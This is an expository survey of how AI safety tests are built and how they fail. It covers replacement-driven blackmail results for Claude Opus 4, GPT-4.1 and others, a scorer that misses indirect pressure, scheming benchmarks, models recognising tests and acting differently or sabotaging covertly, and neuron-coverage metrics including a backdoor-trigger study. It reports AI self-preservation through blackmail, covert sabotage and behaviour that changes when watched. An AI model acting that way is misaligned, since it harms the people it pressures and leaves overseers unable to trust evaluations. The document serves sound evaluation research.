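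Anthropic varied two main factors: whether the model faced replacement, and whether its goal conflicted with the company's plans. None of the 16 models resorted to blackmail when neither factor was present, but Claude Opus 4 did in 96% of runs when both were. Llama 4 Maverick never blackmailed with the standard prompt, but a small addition to the prompt raised its rate to 12%.

In 2026, Thomson used Prism, a team of AI agents that runs experiments on safety tests, to study parts of this prompt that always stay the same. The version under study has seven adjustable settings, including the type of goal and the reason for urgency. Prism removed two passages that none of these settings control. One encouraged the model to work independently, and the other told it not to wait for confirmation. As a control, Prism also made a version that replaced them with neutral sentences of similar length.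 GPT-4.1 then went through each version 40 times:

| Result | Original prompt | Neutral replacement | Passages removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the affair as leverage | 85% | 90% | 88% |
| Openly threatened the executive | 30% | 10% | 12% |
| Put pressure on him through someone else | 32% | 52% | 45% |
| Counted as blackmail by the test's own scorer | 72% | 55% | 57% |

GPT-4.1 used the affair about equally often in all three versions, but the official score fell by 15 to 17 points because the scorer counted only direct pressure on the executive. It flagged all 72 responses that pressured him directly and none of the 39 that worked only through another person (for example, by urging a colleague to confront him). A developer who edited these two passages might mistake the model's less direct approach for an improvement in safety.

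The neutral replacement had about the same effect as the removal, so encouragement to act independently was probably not the cause. The differences may also be partly chance. With 40 runs per version, a gap as large as the one between 72% and 55% would appear about one time in ten even if the wording made no difference. The change in open threats was also not statistically significant after Prism corrected for making 12 comparisons. A later experiment changed the instructions more, and Thomson reports that it produced the same move towards indirect pressure, this time statistically significant.

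Even a longer list of factors might not have included these passages. *SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 agent scenarios for studying scheming, which means secretly pursuing a goal the user did not set. The scenarios vary four factors: whether the agent has a long-term goal, whether it is under pressure, how many hints it gets and which parts of its work are monitored. They also cover 28 categories of tools and four types of harm. This design is far richer than most, but none of the four factors covers how the standing instructions are phrased.

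Small details can also distort comparisons between models, because researchers often adjust a scenario until a particular model misbehaves. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) warn in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that they tailored details of their scenarios to the models they were working with. Another model's low score may only mean that nobody found the version of the scenario that would make it misbehave.

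### Signs that the model is being tested

The most heavily studied cue is any sign that the model is being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in 2025 Needham and colleagues asked frontier models whether transcripts came from tests or real use, and the models did well above chance. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) repeated the exercise with 12 models released between April 2025 and March 2026 and corrected the method. It measured the chance that a model gives a random test transcript a higher "test" score than a random real one. Choosing suitable questions for each model raised this figure by up to 0.08, and a second correction added 0.03 to 0.07, so the original method had probably somewhat understated how well models recognize tests.

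Prompt format seems to be one of the main cues that models use to recognize a test. Donnelly and colleagues trained the open model Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it classified the prompt as a test. With a system prompt that reminded it to do this, the sign appeared in 99.7% of answers to MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, but in only 5% of answers to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. Adding a statement that the conversation was an evaluation raised the HarmBench figure to 94%. On SG-Bench, another safety benchmark, the rate was 1.5% for the original prompts and 19% for the multiple-choice part. The exam layout in the made-up grid is therefore a realistic cue, although this model had special training and may rely on more obvious cues than other models do.

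Models can also recognize tests from clues other than format. In agent scenarios, *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that recognition depended on how plausible the task was. Recognition disappeared when the researchers removed instructions telling the model to reflect on its own situation.

Recognising a test would do no harm if the model then behaved as usual. Anthropic examined this by adding a notice to its blackmail scenario. The notice told Claude Opus 4 that it was either in an evaluation or in real use, and asked it to work out which before acting. The 500 runs split as follows:

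| Claude Opus 4's stated conclusion | Share of runs | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|---|
| The situation is real | 21.4% | 55.1% |
| This is an evaluation | 64.8% | 6.5% |
| No conclusion | 13.8% | Not reported |

The gap between 55.1% and 6.5% is a correlation. The prompt was the same in every run, so something in the model's reasoning may have influenced both whether it concluded that the situation was a test and whether it chose blackmail. A model that had already decided against blackmail might also be more likely to write that the situation was a test.

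Comparing the runs with and without the notice gives more direct evidence. With the notice, the overall blackmail rate was at most 30%, even counting every run without a conclusion as blackmail. Without it, the rate was 86% when the model only faced replacement and 96% when it also had a conflicting goal. The plot, the emails and the threat were the same with and without the notice. However, Anthropic did not try a neutral notice of the same length, and any request to stop and consider the situation might have reduced blackmail.

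Other experiments differ on how much recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. Donnelly and colleagues summarise two that edited a model's written reasoning to add or remove remarks about being tested. The edits changed how often models acted covertly in the experiment by Schoen and colleagues, but had at most small effects on the answers of open models in the one by Knecht and colleagues. Recognition could still have a large effect in the second case, because a model may act on it without mentioning it. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* reports that weakening internal features linked to fake or suspicious content made Claude Sonnet 4.5 mention tests less and misbehave more.

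Recognising a test does not always make models look safer. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (Abdelnabi and Salem, 2025) notes that models may also comply more readily with harmful requests if they see no real consequences. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it wrote that the user might be testing its ability to follow instructions than when it wrote that the user might be testing its limits. This is again a correlation, but it suggests that the kind of test a model suspects matters, and that "recognised the test" is too coarse a category.

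Models that mention a possible test sometimes show little sign of behaving differently. Lynch and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a scenario in which it could sabotage a research project that it had objected to. It covertly sabotaged the project in 7 of the 12 runs in which it mentioned a possible test, and in 4 of the 8 in which it did not. Twenty runs are too few to show whether these rates differ. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) cites a case in which similar uncertainty had practical consequences. An outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a new model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

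### Adding the cue to the grid

Defenders of scenario grids can reasonably reply that a cue can become a factor once someone has found it. A yes/no factor for signs of a test would double ASTRAL's full grid from 420 cells to 840, but a pairwise array would still need only 84 prompts. In the array described earlier, switching the new factor on whenever *i* + *j* is odd is enough to make every category, style and persuasion technique appear both with and without signs of a test.

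The new factor also needs the right values. Suppose a tester had added a factor to the refusal experiment that recorded only whether a request came with an unrelated passage. The average refusal rate across the 20 versions was 39%, against 40% for the original requests. The tester would have concluded that such passages do not matter, although individual ones moved the rate by nearly 40 points in either direction. Similarly, in a scenario about leaking secrets from Anthropic's test, Claude Opus 4 had one of eight goals that all conflicted with the company's plans. Its rate of leaking ranged from 2% to 84%, depending on the goal. A yes/no factor for conflict would put all eight goals in the same cell.

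Testers could also vary incidental details at random, which would separate layout from harm in the exam example. But this mainly keeps those details from biasing the average result. Testers still wouldn't know which detail matters, and effects in opposite directions can cancel out, as they did with the unrelated passages.

Test recognition is even harder to turn into a factor. A tester can control whether the prompt mentions an evaluation, but not whether the model infers one from the rest of the prompt. Given the same prompt, Claude Opus 4 recognized the test in some runs and not in others, so no property of the prompt could separate the two groups.

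All of these remedies except random variation also require someone to suspect the cue first, and the grid doesn't help with that. Shaib and colleagues built on earlier research that found models repeat sentence patterns common in their training data. Prism can try more ideas than a person could, but it still had to pick three features of the prompt from a vast number. It found the shift towards indirect blackmail only while testing whether the passages affected the amount of blackmail.

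Testers can look for signs in a model's written reasoning that it recognizes a test, but these signs are becoming less reliable. Donnelly and colleagues cite a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 detected tests at a rate of 45.5%, up from 12.5% for Claude Opus 4.5, while the rate at which the models mentioned being tested unprompted fell from 11% to 2.3%.

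## Neuron coverage and the experiments that tested it

DeepCT's combinations of neurons built on neuron coverage, a simpler measure that counts neurons one at a time. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) introduced it a year earlier in *DeepXplore* because a tester learns almost nothing about a neural network from code coverage. The program runs much the same lines for every input, while the learned weights determine the answer. In most of the systems they tested, a single random input executed all of the code but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons.

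For a network with the set of neurons *N*, a test suite *T* and a threshold *t*, neuron coverage is

$$NC_t(T) = \frac{|\{n \in N : \text{out}(n, x) > t \text{ for at least one } x \in T\}|}{|N|}$$

Here out(*n*, *x*) is the activation of neuron *n* on input *x*, rescaled so that the least active neuron in a layer scores 0 and the most active one scores 1. Suppose a layer has five neurons and the suite has two tests:

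| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Test 2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

At a threshold of 0.25, the two tests cover A, B, D and E (80%), but at 0.75 they cover only A and B (40%).

DeepXplore also generates tests. It takes several networks trained for the same task and an input on which they agree. It then alters the input step by step to make one network disagree with the others and to activate more neurons. It chooses each change using the networks' gradients, which show how a small change to each pixel would affect each neuron. Disagreement suggests that at least one network is wrong, so nobody has to label the new inputs by hand. The method found thousands of faults in 15 networks with 132,057 neurons in total. One driving network correctly turned left on one image but steered into the guardrail on a slightly darker version.

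DeepXplore's tests covered 34.4% more neurons than the same number of random inputs, as expected of a method that searches for coverage. The faults it found are not evidence that coverage helped, because the method also searched for disagreement. Pei and colleagues expected that high coverage alone might not find many faults. They included coverage because a search for disagreement alone might keep finding the same fault in different forms.

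Their motivating example is a network that tells faces from cars. One neuron responds to noses and another to the colour red, and the network might mistake a clown with a red nose for a car. Random tests would rarely include a clown, and neuron coverage would not reveal the omission, because an ordinary face covers the first neuron and a red car covers the second.

### Sections, boundaries and top neurons

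A single threshold ignores most of what a neuron does. Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, proposed finer criteria, starting from the lowest and highest value that each neuron reached on the training data. *k*-multisection coverage divides this range into *k* equal sections and counts how many of them the tests reach:

$$KMNC_k(T) = \frac{\sum_{n \in N} \text{number of sections of } n \text{ reached by } T}{k \, |N|}$$

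If the numbers in the five-neuron example are raw outputs, and each neuron ranged from 0 to 1 in training, then dividing each range into four sections gives 20 sections to cover. The first test reaches one section of each neuron, or 5 in total, and the second adds 3 more, so coverage is 8/20, or 40%. *DeepGini* (2019) points out that nearly every test, taken alone, has the same score under this definition, because it lands in one section of each neuron. Testers can therefore use the criterion to compare suites, but not to choose which input to try first.

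Two other criteria count values outside the training range. Let *U* be the set of neurons that exceed their highest training value on at least one test, and *L* the set of neurons that fall below their lowest. Neuron boundary coverage and strong neuron activation coverage are

$$NBC(T) = \frac{|U| + |L|}{2|N|}, \qquad SNAC(T) = \frac{|U|}{|N|}$$

Both are zero in the example. A third test in which neuron C's output was 1.3 would raise the first to 10% and the second to 20%.

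Top-*k* neuron coverage is the share of neurons that are among the *k* most active in their layer on at least one test. For *k* = 2, the first test covers A and E and the second covers B and E, so together they cover three of the five neurons, or 60%. This criterion needs no threshold, but it does require a choice of *k*.

The choice of threshold matters a great deal in practice. Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, measured the neuron coverage that standard test sets achieve on several image networks:

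| Network | Threshold 0 | Threshold 0.2 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 (handwritten digits) | 100% | 62% | 31% | 24% |
| LeNet-5 (handwritten digits) | 96% | 86% | 74% | 67% |
| ResNet20 (small colour photos) | 100% | 100% | 99% | 14% |
| TinyTaxiNet (airport runways) | 68% | 68% | 62% | 53% |

ResNet20 looks like the most thoroughly tested of the four networks at a threshold of 0.5 and the least at 0.75. The score also stops rising early. On LeNet-5, it reached the maximum with a tenth of the test set. In another experiment with digits, 800 images of a single digit covered every neuron at a threshold of 0.

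All these criteria rest on the assumption that a suite with higher coverage is a better suite. DeepGauge supported this assumption by adding adversarial images to ordinary test sets. Coverage rose, and Ma and colleagues concluded that higher coverage potentially indicates a better chance of finding faults. The result shows that images chosen to fool a network also produce unusual activations, but not that a tester who looks for unusual activations will find more faults.

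### The test with 2,095 suites

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tested the assumption by raising coverage. They used eight networks and three datasets: handwritten digits, small colour photos and images from a car's camera. They altered balanced sets of 100 images with two standard attacks. Projected gradient descent changes the pixels in whatever direction increases the network's error, but limits how far any pixel can move. The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for a small change that produces a wrong answer.

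Neither attack normally changes neuron coverage much, so Harel-Canada and colleagues added a regularizer, which is an extra term in the quantity the attack tries to minimise:

$$\text{attack objective} + \lambda \sum_l D\big(\text{out}_l(x + \delta),\, U\big)$$

Here *x* is the original image, δ is the change to it, and out_*l* gives the activations of layer *l*. *U* is now the uniform distribution, in which every neuron has an equal share of the layer's activation, and *D* measures how far the real activations are from it. An image that activates a few neurons strongly and the rest weakly therefore gets a large penalty. The attack can reduce the penalty by making the less active neurons more active, which pushes some of them over the threshold. The weight λ ranged from 0 to 100,000. At a threshold of 0.2, coverage rose by an average of 17% of its original value.

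This produced 2,095 test suites with more than 200,000 images. For each of the 64 combinations of eight networks, two attacks and four thresholds, Harel-Canada and colleagues calculated the correlation between coverage and the share of images that the network got wrong. They also correlated coverage with how natural the images looked and with how evenly the network's answers were spread over the possible classes. They counted a correlation of at least 0.7 as strong.

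| Property of the test suite | Strong positive link with coverage | Negative link with coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Faults found | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Natural-looking images | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Balanced outputs | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

The two strong correlations for faults came from the same network under the same attack, at neighbouring thresholds. Under the other attack, the correlations for that network at those thresholds were slightly negative, and a developer could not have known in advance which result to expect.

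The abstract goes further and claims that higher coverage leads to fewer faults being found, but the correlations support this less well. Of the 64 correlations, 33 were negative, 23 were positive and 8 were missing, and most were weak. For seven of the eight pairs of attack and threshold, the average correlation across the networks was between −0.08 and 0.10. The regularizer also adds a second objective to the attack. As its weight λ rose from 0 to 100,000, the average success rate of the attacks fell from 65% to 35%. Any negative correlation may therefore be partly due to the attack's competing objectives rather than to high coverage itself.

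The finding about natural images is stronger. Harel-Canada and colleagues left out the digits and applied two standard realism scores to the other four networks, which again gave 64 results. One score measures whether a separate image network recognises clear and varied objects in the images. The other measures how far the altered images are from the originals in that network's representation. One pair of suites had coverage of 29% and 33%, but distances from the originals of 0.10 and 2.96.

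The regularizer explains why this can happen. A photo of a truck normally makes some neurons respond strongly and leaves others quiet, and that uneven pattern is part of how the network represents a truck. The regularizer rewards the attack for flattening the pattern, but not for keeping the image looking like a truck. The attack's limits on pixel changes only partly preserve the truck's appearance. A different method might raise coverage with realistic images, so the result partly reflects this way of generating tests. DeepXplore had a similar problem, however. Harel-Canada and colleagues found that it turned many driving scenes completely white while keeping the original steering angle as the correct answer.

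For balanced outputs, they used a measure from ecology called evenness. If *p_c* is the share of the network's answers that fall in class *c*, and there are *m* classes, it is

$$E = \frac{-\sum_{c} p_c \log p_c}{\log m}$$

It equals 1 when all classes are equally common and 0 when every answer is the same. Harel-Canada and colleagues conclude that raising coverage creates bias, but only 21 correlations were negative, and the average correlation over the networks was slightly positive for every attack and threshold. A follow-up experiment gives better evidence of how bias can arise. Images of the digit 8 tended to activate more neurons than images of other digits, so making other digits look like an 8 was an easy way to raise coverage. When Harel-Canada and colleagues altered 30 images of each digit to raise coverage by about 40%, the network classified 45% of the altered images as an 8.

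### Attacks, robustness and retraining

If coverage does so little, the faults that earlier coverage-driven tools found need another explanation. In *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), Li and colleagues argue that the tools probably found these faults by searching for inputs close to an original that would fool the network, not by reaching high coverage. Adversarial examples are so common in all parts of the space that the criteria divide up that such a search can find them almost anywhere. The paper's preliminary experiments don't settle the matter, but they point to the missing control, which is to run the same search without the coverage goal.

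Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner (2022), in *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?*, ran a comparison of this kind. They used YOLOv3, a network that finds objects in images, on photos of crowds. They altered the photos either with natural changes, such as different brightness or cropping, or with an adversarial attack. An altered photo counted as a fault if the network's precision fell to at most 60% (or, in a stricter version, 30%) of its original value. Some versions also required the altered photo to have higher coverage than the original. Pavlitskaya and colleagues then retrained the network with the faults added to its training data. The table gives the average improvement in precision relative to the original network:

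| Source of the faults | Higher coverage required? | Clean photos | Adversarial photos | Corrupted photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural changes | Yes | 26.3% | 60.3% | 36.7% |
| Natural changes | No | 25.9% | 63.5% | 39.3% |
| Adversarial attack | Yes | 26.4% | 63.5% | 35.9% |
| Adversarial attack | No | 27.2% | 67.2% | 36.4% |

Retraining helped in every case, but the coverage requirement did not add to the benefit. The networks trained without the requirement did slightly better in five of the six comparisons. These small differences don't show that coverage does harm, because each row without the requirement averages only two networks. The requirement also can only remove photos from the retraining data.

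Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) looked for a link between neuron coverage and robustness across many more networks in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*. They trained 25 image classifiers, attacked each in three ways, and retrained each one separately on the adversarial images from each attack. This gave 100 networks, including the originals. One of their robustness measures, the CLEVER score, estimates the smallest change to an input that could make the network err. Neuron coverage had a weak negative correlation with this score, between −0.16 and −0.29.

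That comparison kept the test images fixed and varied the networks, so it cannot show which of two suites is better for testing one network. In a second comparison, closer to how a developer would use coverage, Dong and colleagues checked whether the adversarial images that added the most coverage also led to the greatest gain in robustness after retraining. They found no positive link for any criterion, and for top-*k* coverage on the colour photos the link was negative. They suggest that retraining differs from ordinary debugging because it may change the whole network rather than repair a single bug.

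One result is somewhat more favorable to coverage. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) replicates a 2020 experiment by Yan and colleagues that compared coverage-driven tests with attacks that use gradients to increase the network's error. The replication confirms that the coverage-driven tests found fewer faults and improved robustness less. But they found different faults, which retraining on the gradient-based attacks did not repair, so they can still be worth running. This doesn't prove that coverage led them to those faults, though, because the two methods also searched in different ways.

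### What the negative results leave open

Harel-Canada and colleagues report a lack of correlation and warn against making neuron coverage the only goal when generating tests, but they do not call it useless. They compare their result with the weak link that Inozemtseva and Holmes found for code coverage. Their own suites all had 100 images, so suite size could not have created a correlation, as it partly did in the Java study. Chen and colleagues' objection that little variation is left to explain when nearly all suites find the faults applies here as well. In about 23% of the suites, the attack succeeded on every image, so among those suites higher coverage could not have been linked with more faults.

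Ordinary code coverage still did better than neuron coverage in this comparison. It remained clearly linked to faults in at least one of the Java programs, while whether neuron coverage had a positive or negative link depended on the network and the attack. Chen and colleagues also found that choosing tests for their code coverage worked better than choosing them at random. In the crowd experiment, a similar use of neuron coverage brought no gain.

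Most of these experiments also used adversarial images, which are only one kind of fault. A backdoor is a better model for a cue that nobody listed. It is a pattern that someone has secretly trained a network to react to. Usman and colleagues added a small white square to the corner of 600 of the 60,000 training images of digits, so that the network learned to label any image with the square as a 7. They then replaced up to 10% of a set of 1,000 clean test images with images that had the square.

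Neuron coverage did not rise at any threshold, and at 0.5 it fell. *k*-multisection coverage and both criteria for values outside the training range rose. In the clean suite, no neuron exceeded its training range on more than one image, but at least one neuron did so on about 65 of the 100 images with the square. The trigger's effect inside the network therefore showed up only in criteria that measure how strongly neurons respond.

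This is the most encouraging result for a tester who worries about unlisted cues, but it depends on two conditions. First, the test suite already contained the white square, and a tester could not have learned to try one from a low boundary score on the clean suite. Second, the ranges have to come from data without the trigger. If that data had included the 600 altered training images, the square would probably have looked normal.

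### Why a neuron is a poor unit to count

Unlike a neuron, a line of code either runs or doesn't, and it does the same thing each time. DeepXplore assumed that each neuron picks out its own property of the input, but Harel-Canada and colleagues object that many neurons respond to more than one property, like those that fire on both poetry and dice. If an image of dice activates such a neuron, poetry counts as covered too. Scoring neurons individually also ignores combinations. In a driving network with one neuron for vehicles and one for stop signs, a single image with both gives full coverage, even if the test suite has no image with only a vehicle or only a stop sign.

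Crossing a threshold once is also weak evidence that the tests have examined what a neuron does. Usman and colleagues note that differences in a network's behaviour come from the neurons' exact values. Finer sections record important variation that coarse criteria miss, but they also count differences that don't matter. With 1,000 sections per neuron, full coverage takes at least 1,000 tests, and Xie, Li and colleagues (2022) argue in *NPC* that many such tests would trigger nearly the same decision.

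Xie and colleagues try to count only the neurons that matter to the network's answer. They trace each answer backwards through the layers to find the path of neurons that contributed most to it, then group similar paths together. When they switched off the neurons on these paths, 98.9% of the answers changed on average. Path coverage could also distinguish between test suites of equal size with different numbers of natural errors, whereas Li and colleagues had found that the older criteria could not. Other researchers measure the spread of a whole layer's activations instead of single neurons, although Kim and colleagues question whether the best-known measure of this type meets the basic requirements for coverage.

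In the made-up exam example, neuron coverage would not reveal the gap even if a neuron responded only to exam layout. The harmful exam questions would activate that neuron, so it would count as covered even if the suite contained no harmless exam questions.

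## Coverage from the spread of a layer's activations

Neuron coverage doesn't detect the gap in the exam example because it doesn't account for how neurons vary together. Two later proposals treat a layer's activations as one point in space. Surprise adequacy measures how far a test's point is from the points of the training data, and Neural Coverage (NLC) measures how widely the points of a test suite are spread.

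### Distance from the training data

Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, argued that a good test suite should range from inputs that resemble the training data to inputs that differ greatly from it. One of their two measures of this difference, the likelihood version, places a small bell curve around the activations of each training input and adds the curves up. The sum estimates how common each region of activation space is, and the surprise of a new input is the negative logarithm of the estimate at that input's activations.

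The distance version works only for classifiers. Let *α(x)* be the activations for a new input *x*. Let *a* be the nearest training input that the network puts in the same class, and *b* the training input nearest to *a* that it puts in a different class. The surprise of *x* is

$$DSA(x) = \frac{\|\alpha(x) - \alpha(a)\|}{\|\alpha(a) - \alpha(b)\|}$$

Suppose a network labels a new photo as a cat. If the nearest training image of a cat is 2 units away, and that image is 4 units from the nearest training image of another class, the surprise is 2/4, or 0.5. If the photo were 6 units from the same cat image, the surprise would be 6/4, or 1.5.

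To get a coverage criterion, the tester chooses an upper limit and divides the range from zero to that limit into *n* equal buckets:

$$SC(T) = \frac{\text{number of buckets that contain at least one test in } T}{n}$$

With a limit of 2 and four buckets, the two photos fall into the first and third buckets, so coverage is 50%. A photo with a surprise of 2.7 would not count toward coverage. The limit is necessary because surprise has no natural maximum, and very surprising inputs, such as a traffic sign shown to an animal classifier, may be irrelevant.

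Surprise coverage never falls when tests are added, does not depend on their order and cannot exceed 100%, but someone has to choose the limit and the buckets. For the likelihood version, Kim, Feldt and Yoo set the limit by hand, at values from 5 to 2,000 depending on the network. They used 1,000 buckets, and because each test lands in at most one, full coverage would take at least 1,000 tests.

They also tested whether retraining works better on images that vary more in surprise. They retrained networks on sets of 100 altered images, drawn either from the full range of surprise or only from its lower quarter, half or three quarters. The full range gave the best results in 13 of 23 comparisons. Every set was the same size, so the number of images cannot explain this. But only the full range included the most surprising images, and these may have mattered more than the variety.

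Whether the measure works can depend on the choice of layer. Kim, Feldt and Yoo used the likelihood version to tell ordinary images of handwritten digits from images altered by the Carlini-Wagner attack. The score was 99.6% with one layer, where 50% is chance, but 38% with the last hidden layer, so the altered images tended to look less surprising there than the originals.

Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021), in *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, found that results also depend on chance in training. They trained the same network 100 times and used surprise to detect adversarial digits. The likelihood version scored between 88% and 96% across these runs. The distance version was steadier but slow, because it compares every test input with every training input. On a laptop, the original code needed nearly five minutes for 10,000 small images. A faster program cut this to 13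 seconds, and using only a third of the training data reduced detection of adversarial images by less than 1%. Sampling like this would be essential for a language model, whose training data is far larger and often unpublished.

A surprise score has a more basic limitation for a tester looking for unlisted cues. It measures how far an input is from the training data but not in which direction, so an odd layout and a rare dialect can fall into the same bucket. Exam questions may score low if the training data contained many of them, even if their layout affects when the model refuses.

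### Neural Coverage

Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, objected to cutting continuous activations, or distances between them, into pieces. They drew up eight requirements for a coverage criterion and designed NLC to meet all of them:

| Requirement | How NLC addresses it |
|---|---|
| Describe each neuron's output as a continuous quantity | Uses variance instead of a threshold |
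| Capture correlations between neurons | Uses the covariance of every pair |
| Capture how a layer's outputs are distributed | Uses the whole covariance matrix, which describes how the cloud of points is stretched and rotated |
| Respond to dense and sparse regions | Rises when outlying points appear |
| Be able to use knowledge from the training data | Can start from the training data's covariance matrix |
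| Run as matrix operations, which are fast on modern hardware | Consists of such operations |
| Allow cheap updates when new tests arrive | Combines old and new averages without revisiting old tests |
| Have no settings for the user to choose | Has none |

The covariance of two neurons is the average, over all tests, of the product of their deviations from their own means. It is positive if the neurons tend to rise together and zero if they show no linear relationship. The covariance of a neuron with itself is its variance. If layer *l* has *m_l* neurons and Σ^l is its table of covariances, then

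$$NLC(T) = \sum_l \frac{1}{m_l^2} \sum_{i=1}^{m_l} \sum_{j=1}^{m_l} \left|\Sigma^l_{ij}\right|$$

The exam example shows how this works. Suppose a layer has one neuron for harmful requests and one for exam layout, and each outputs 2 when its property is present and 0 otherwise. The original suite has equal numbers of harmful exam questions, (2, 2), and harmless chats, (0, 0). Now the tester fills the gap with equal numbers of harmful chats, (2, 0), and harmless exam questions, (0, 2). The covariance matrices before and after are

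$$\Sigma_{\text{before}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma_{\text{after}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

NLC is 4/4 = 1 before the new tests are added and 2/4 = 0.5 after, even though these are the tests that would separate harm from layout. NLC counts correlation between neurons as a sign of activity, so it gives a higher score to a suite in which two properties always occur together.

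Yuan and colleagues nevertheless reported strong results. In their main experiment, they compared a real test set with noisy copies of only 100 of its images. They assumed that the real set was the most diverse and should score highest, followed by the larger set of copies and then the smaller one. The table shows how much each set added to the coverage of the training data for ResNet50, an image network, on small colour photos:

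| Criterion | 10,000 real images | 100,000 noisy copies | 10,000 noisy copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 2.15% | 4.54% | 2.52% |
| *k*-multisection coverage, 100 sections | 8.52% | 28.37% | 26.96% |
| Distance-based surprise, new buckets | 146 | 426 | 307 |
| NLC | 1.03 | 0.47 | 0.05 |

Only NLC gave the expected order, and it did so for all three image classifiers on two datasets and for a network that classified film reviews. Scores on the older criteria mostly rose with the number of images or, for surprise, with the images' distance from the training data.

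NLC also rose more for images designed to cause errors. Adversarial versions of the 10,000 test images added 8.6 to ResNet50's score, while the originals added about 1.0. To check whether altered pixels alone could explain the increase, Yuan and colleagues applied the same kinds of alteration to 1,000 test images without changing the network's answers. They assumed that these harmless images should score above zero but below the full test set, and NLC met this condition for every network and attack. Neuron boundary coverage, which counts activations outside the training range, failed the check every time.

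Finally, they used each criterion to guide a search for faults. A program repeatedly altered images, for example by rotating or blurring them, and kept only those that raised coverage. With NLC, ResNet50 misclassified 8,716 of the 10,000 kept images. With neuron coverage, it misclassified 1,063 of 1,817. Random alteration led to 4,730 errors in 10,000 images, but that search kept the first attempt each time, whereas the guided searches could reject up to 50 attempts. Comparing NLC with the other criteria is therefore fairer, and NLC also found more faults than any of them.

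### More tests, lower scores

Kim and colleagues accept the design of this last experiment but argue that NLC is not a coverage criterion. (Two of them, Jinhan Kim and Shin Yoo, had also proposed surprise adequacy, which competes with NLC.) Their simplest example has a single neuron and two tests, with activations of +10 and −10. The mean is 0 and the variance is 100. If the tester adds two tests with activations of +5 and −5, the variance becomes

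$$\frac{10^2 + (-10)^2 + 5^2 + (-5)^2}{4} = 62.5$$

The larger suite contains everything in the smaller one, and the new tests might be important borderline cases, but the score has fallen by more than a third. This is not a rare accident. If a suite has *n* tests with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, a new test with activation *x* lowers the variance whenever

$$|x - \mu| < \sigma \sqrt{\frac{n+1}{n}}$$

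In a large suite, adding a test lowers a neuron's variance if the neuron's activation on that test is within about one standard deviation of its mean. If the activations follow a bell curve, this will happen for about 68% of new tests.

Yuan and colleagues knew that variance can fall, so they update the score only when the variance rises. In the example, the program would ignore +5 and −5, and the score would stay at 100. If those two tests come first, the program keeps them because they raise the score from 0 to 25, and then keeps +10 and −10 because they raise it to 62.5. The same four tests therefore score 100 or 62.5, depending on their order.

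Kim and colleagues shuffled each test set 20 times to see how much the order of the tests affects the score. The lowest score was 0.84% to 4.22% below the highest for the small colour photos, and 7.46% to 10.42% below it for ImageNet, a much larger collection. These differences are small compared with the gap between real images and noisy copies, but they could easily hide the effect of a few added tests. The rule also does not help in the exam example, because the harmful chats and harmless exam questions lower the score, so the program would discard them.

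In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) found both problems in language models. They started with 5,000 texts that a model handled correctly and added 5,000 altered versions that it got wrong. NLC fell in all 13 comparisons on Llama-2, BERT and T5 when they used the plain formula. The version that counts only increases rose in nine comparisons and fell in four, which they attribute to the order of the texts. Neither version responded significantly more to alterations that caused errors than to those that did not. Most of the older criteria did, but the altered texts that caused errors added only about 0.3% to coverage.

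NLC did rise when the texts became more varied in subject or meaning. For Llama-2, a suite with two classes of text scored 0.180, while a suite of the same size with one class scored 0.106. It is less clear that NLC would detect a small cue. Ren and colleagues averaged each neuron's activation over all tokens of a text, so a strong activation on one token in a hundred would almost vanish.

Yuan and colleagues deliberately gave NLC no maximum. They point out that the training photos alone can bring neuron coverage to 100% at a low threshold, after which it can no longer guide testing. They advise developers to make NLC as high as they can. Kim and colleagues reply that developers then cannot know when to stop, though they agree that a score without a maximum can still guide an automatic search.

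### What one number leaves out

NLC adds up the scores of all layers, but Kim and colleagues found that the last layer supplied over 89% of the total for every network and dataset they tried. A layer can dominate simply because its activations are larger. Multiplying all its activations by ten would multiply its covariances by a hundred, even if the network's outputs stayed the same. A measure meant to cover every layer should not depend so heavily on the last one, even though that layer may well be the most informative. Kim and colleagues recommend a separate score for each layer, though one suite may then score higher than another on some layers and lower on others.

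Much is also lost within a layer. Kim and colleagues compare two covariance matrices for three neurons:

$$\Sigma_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 4 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 & 2 \\ 0 & 4 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

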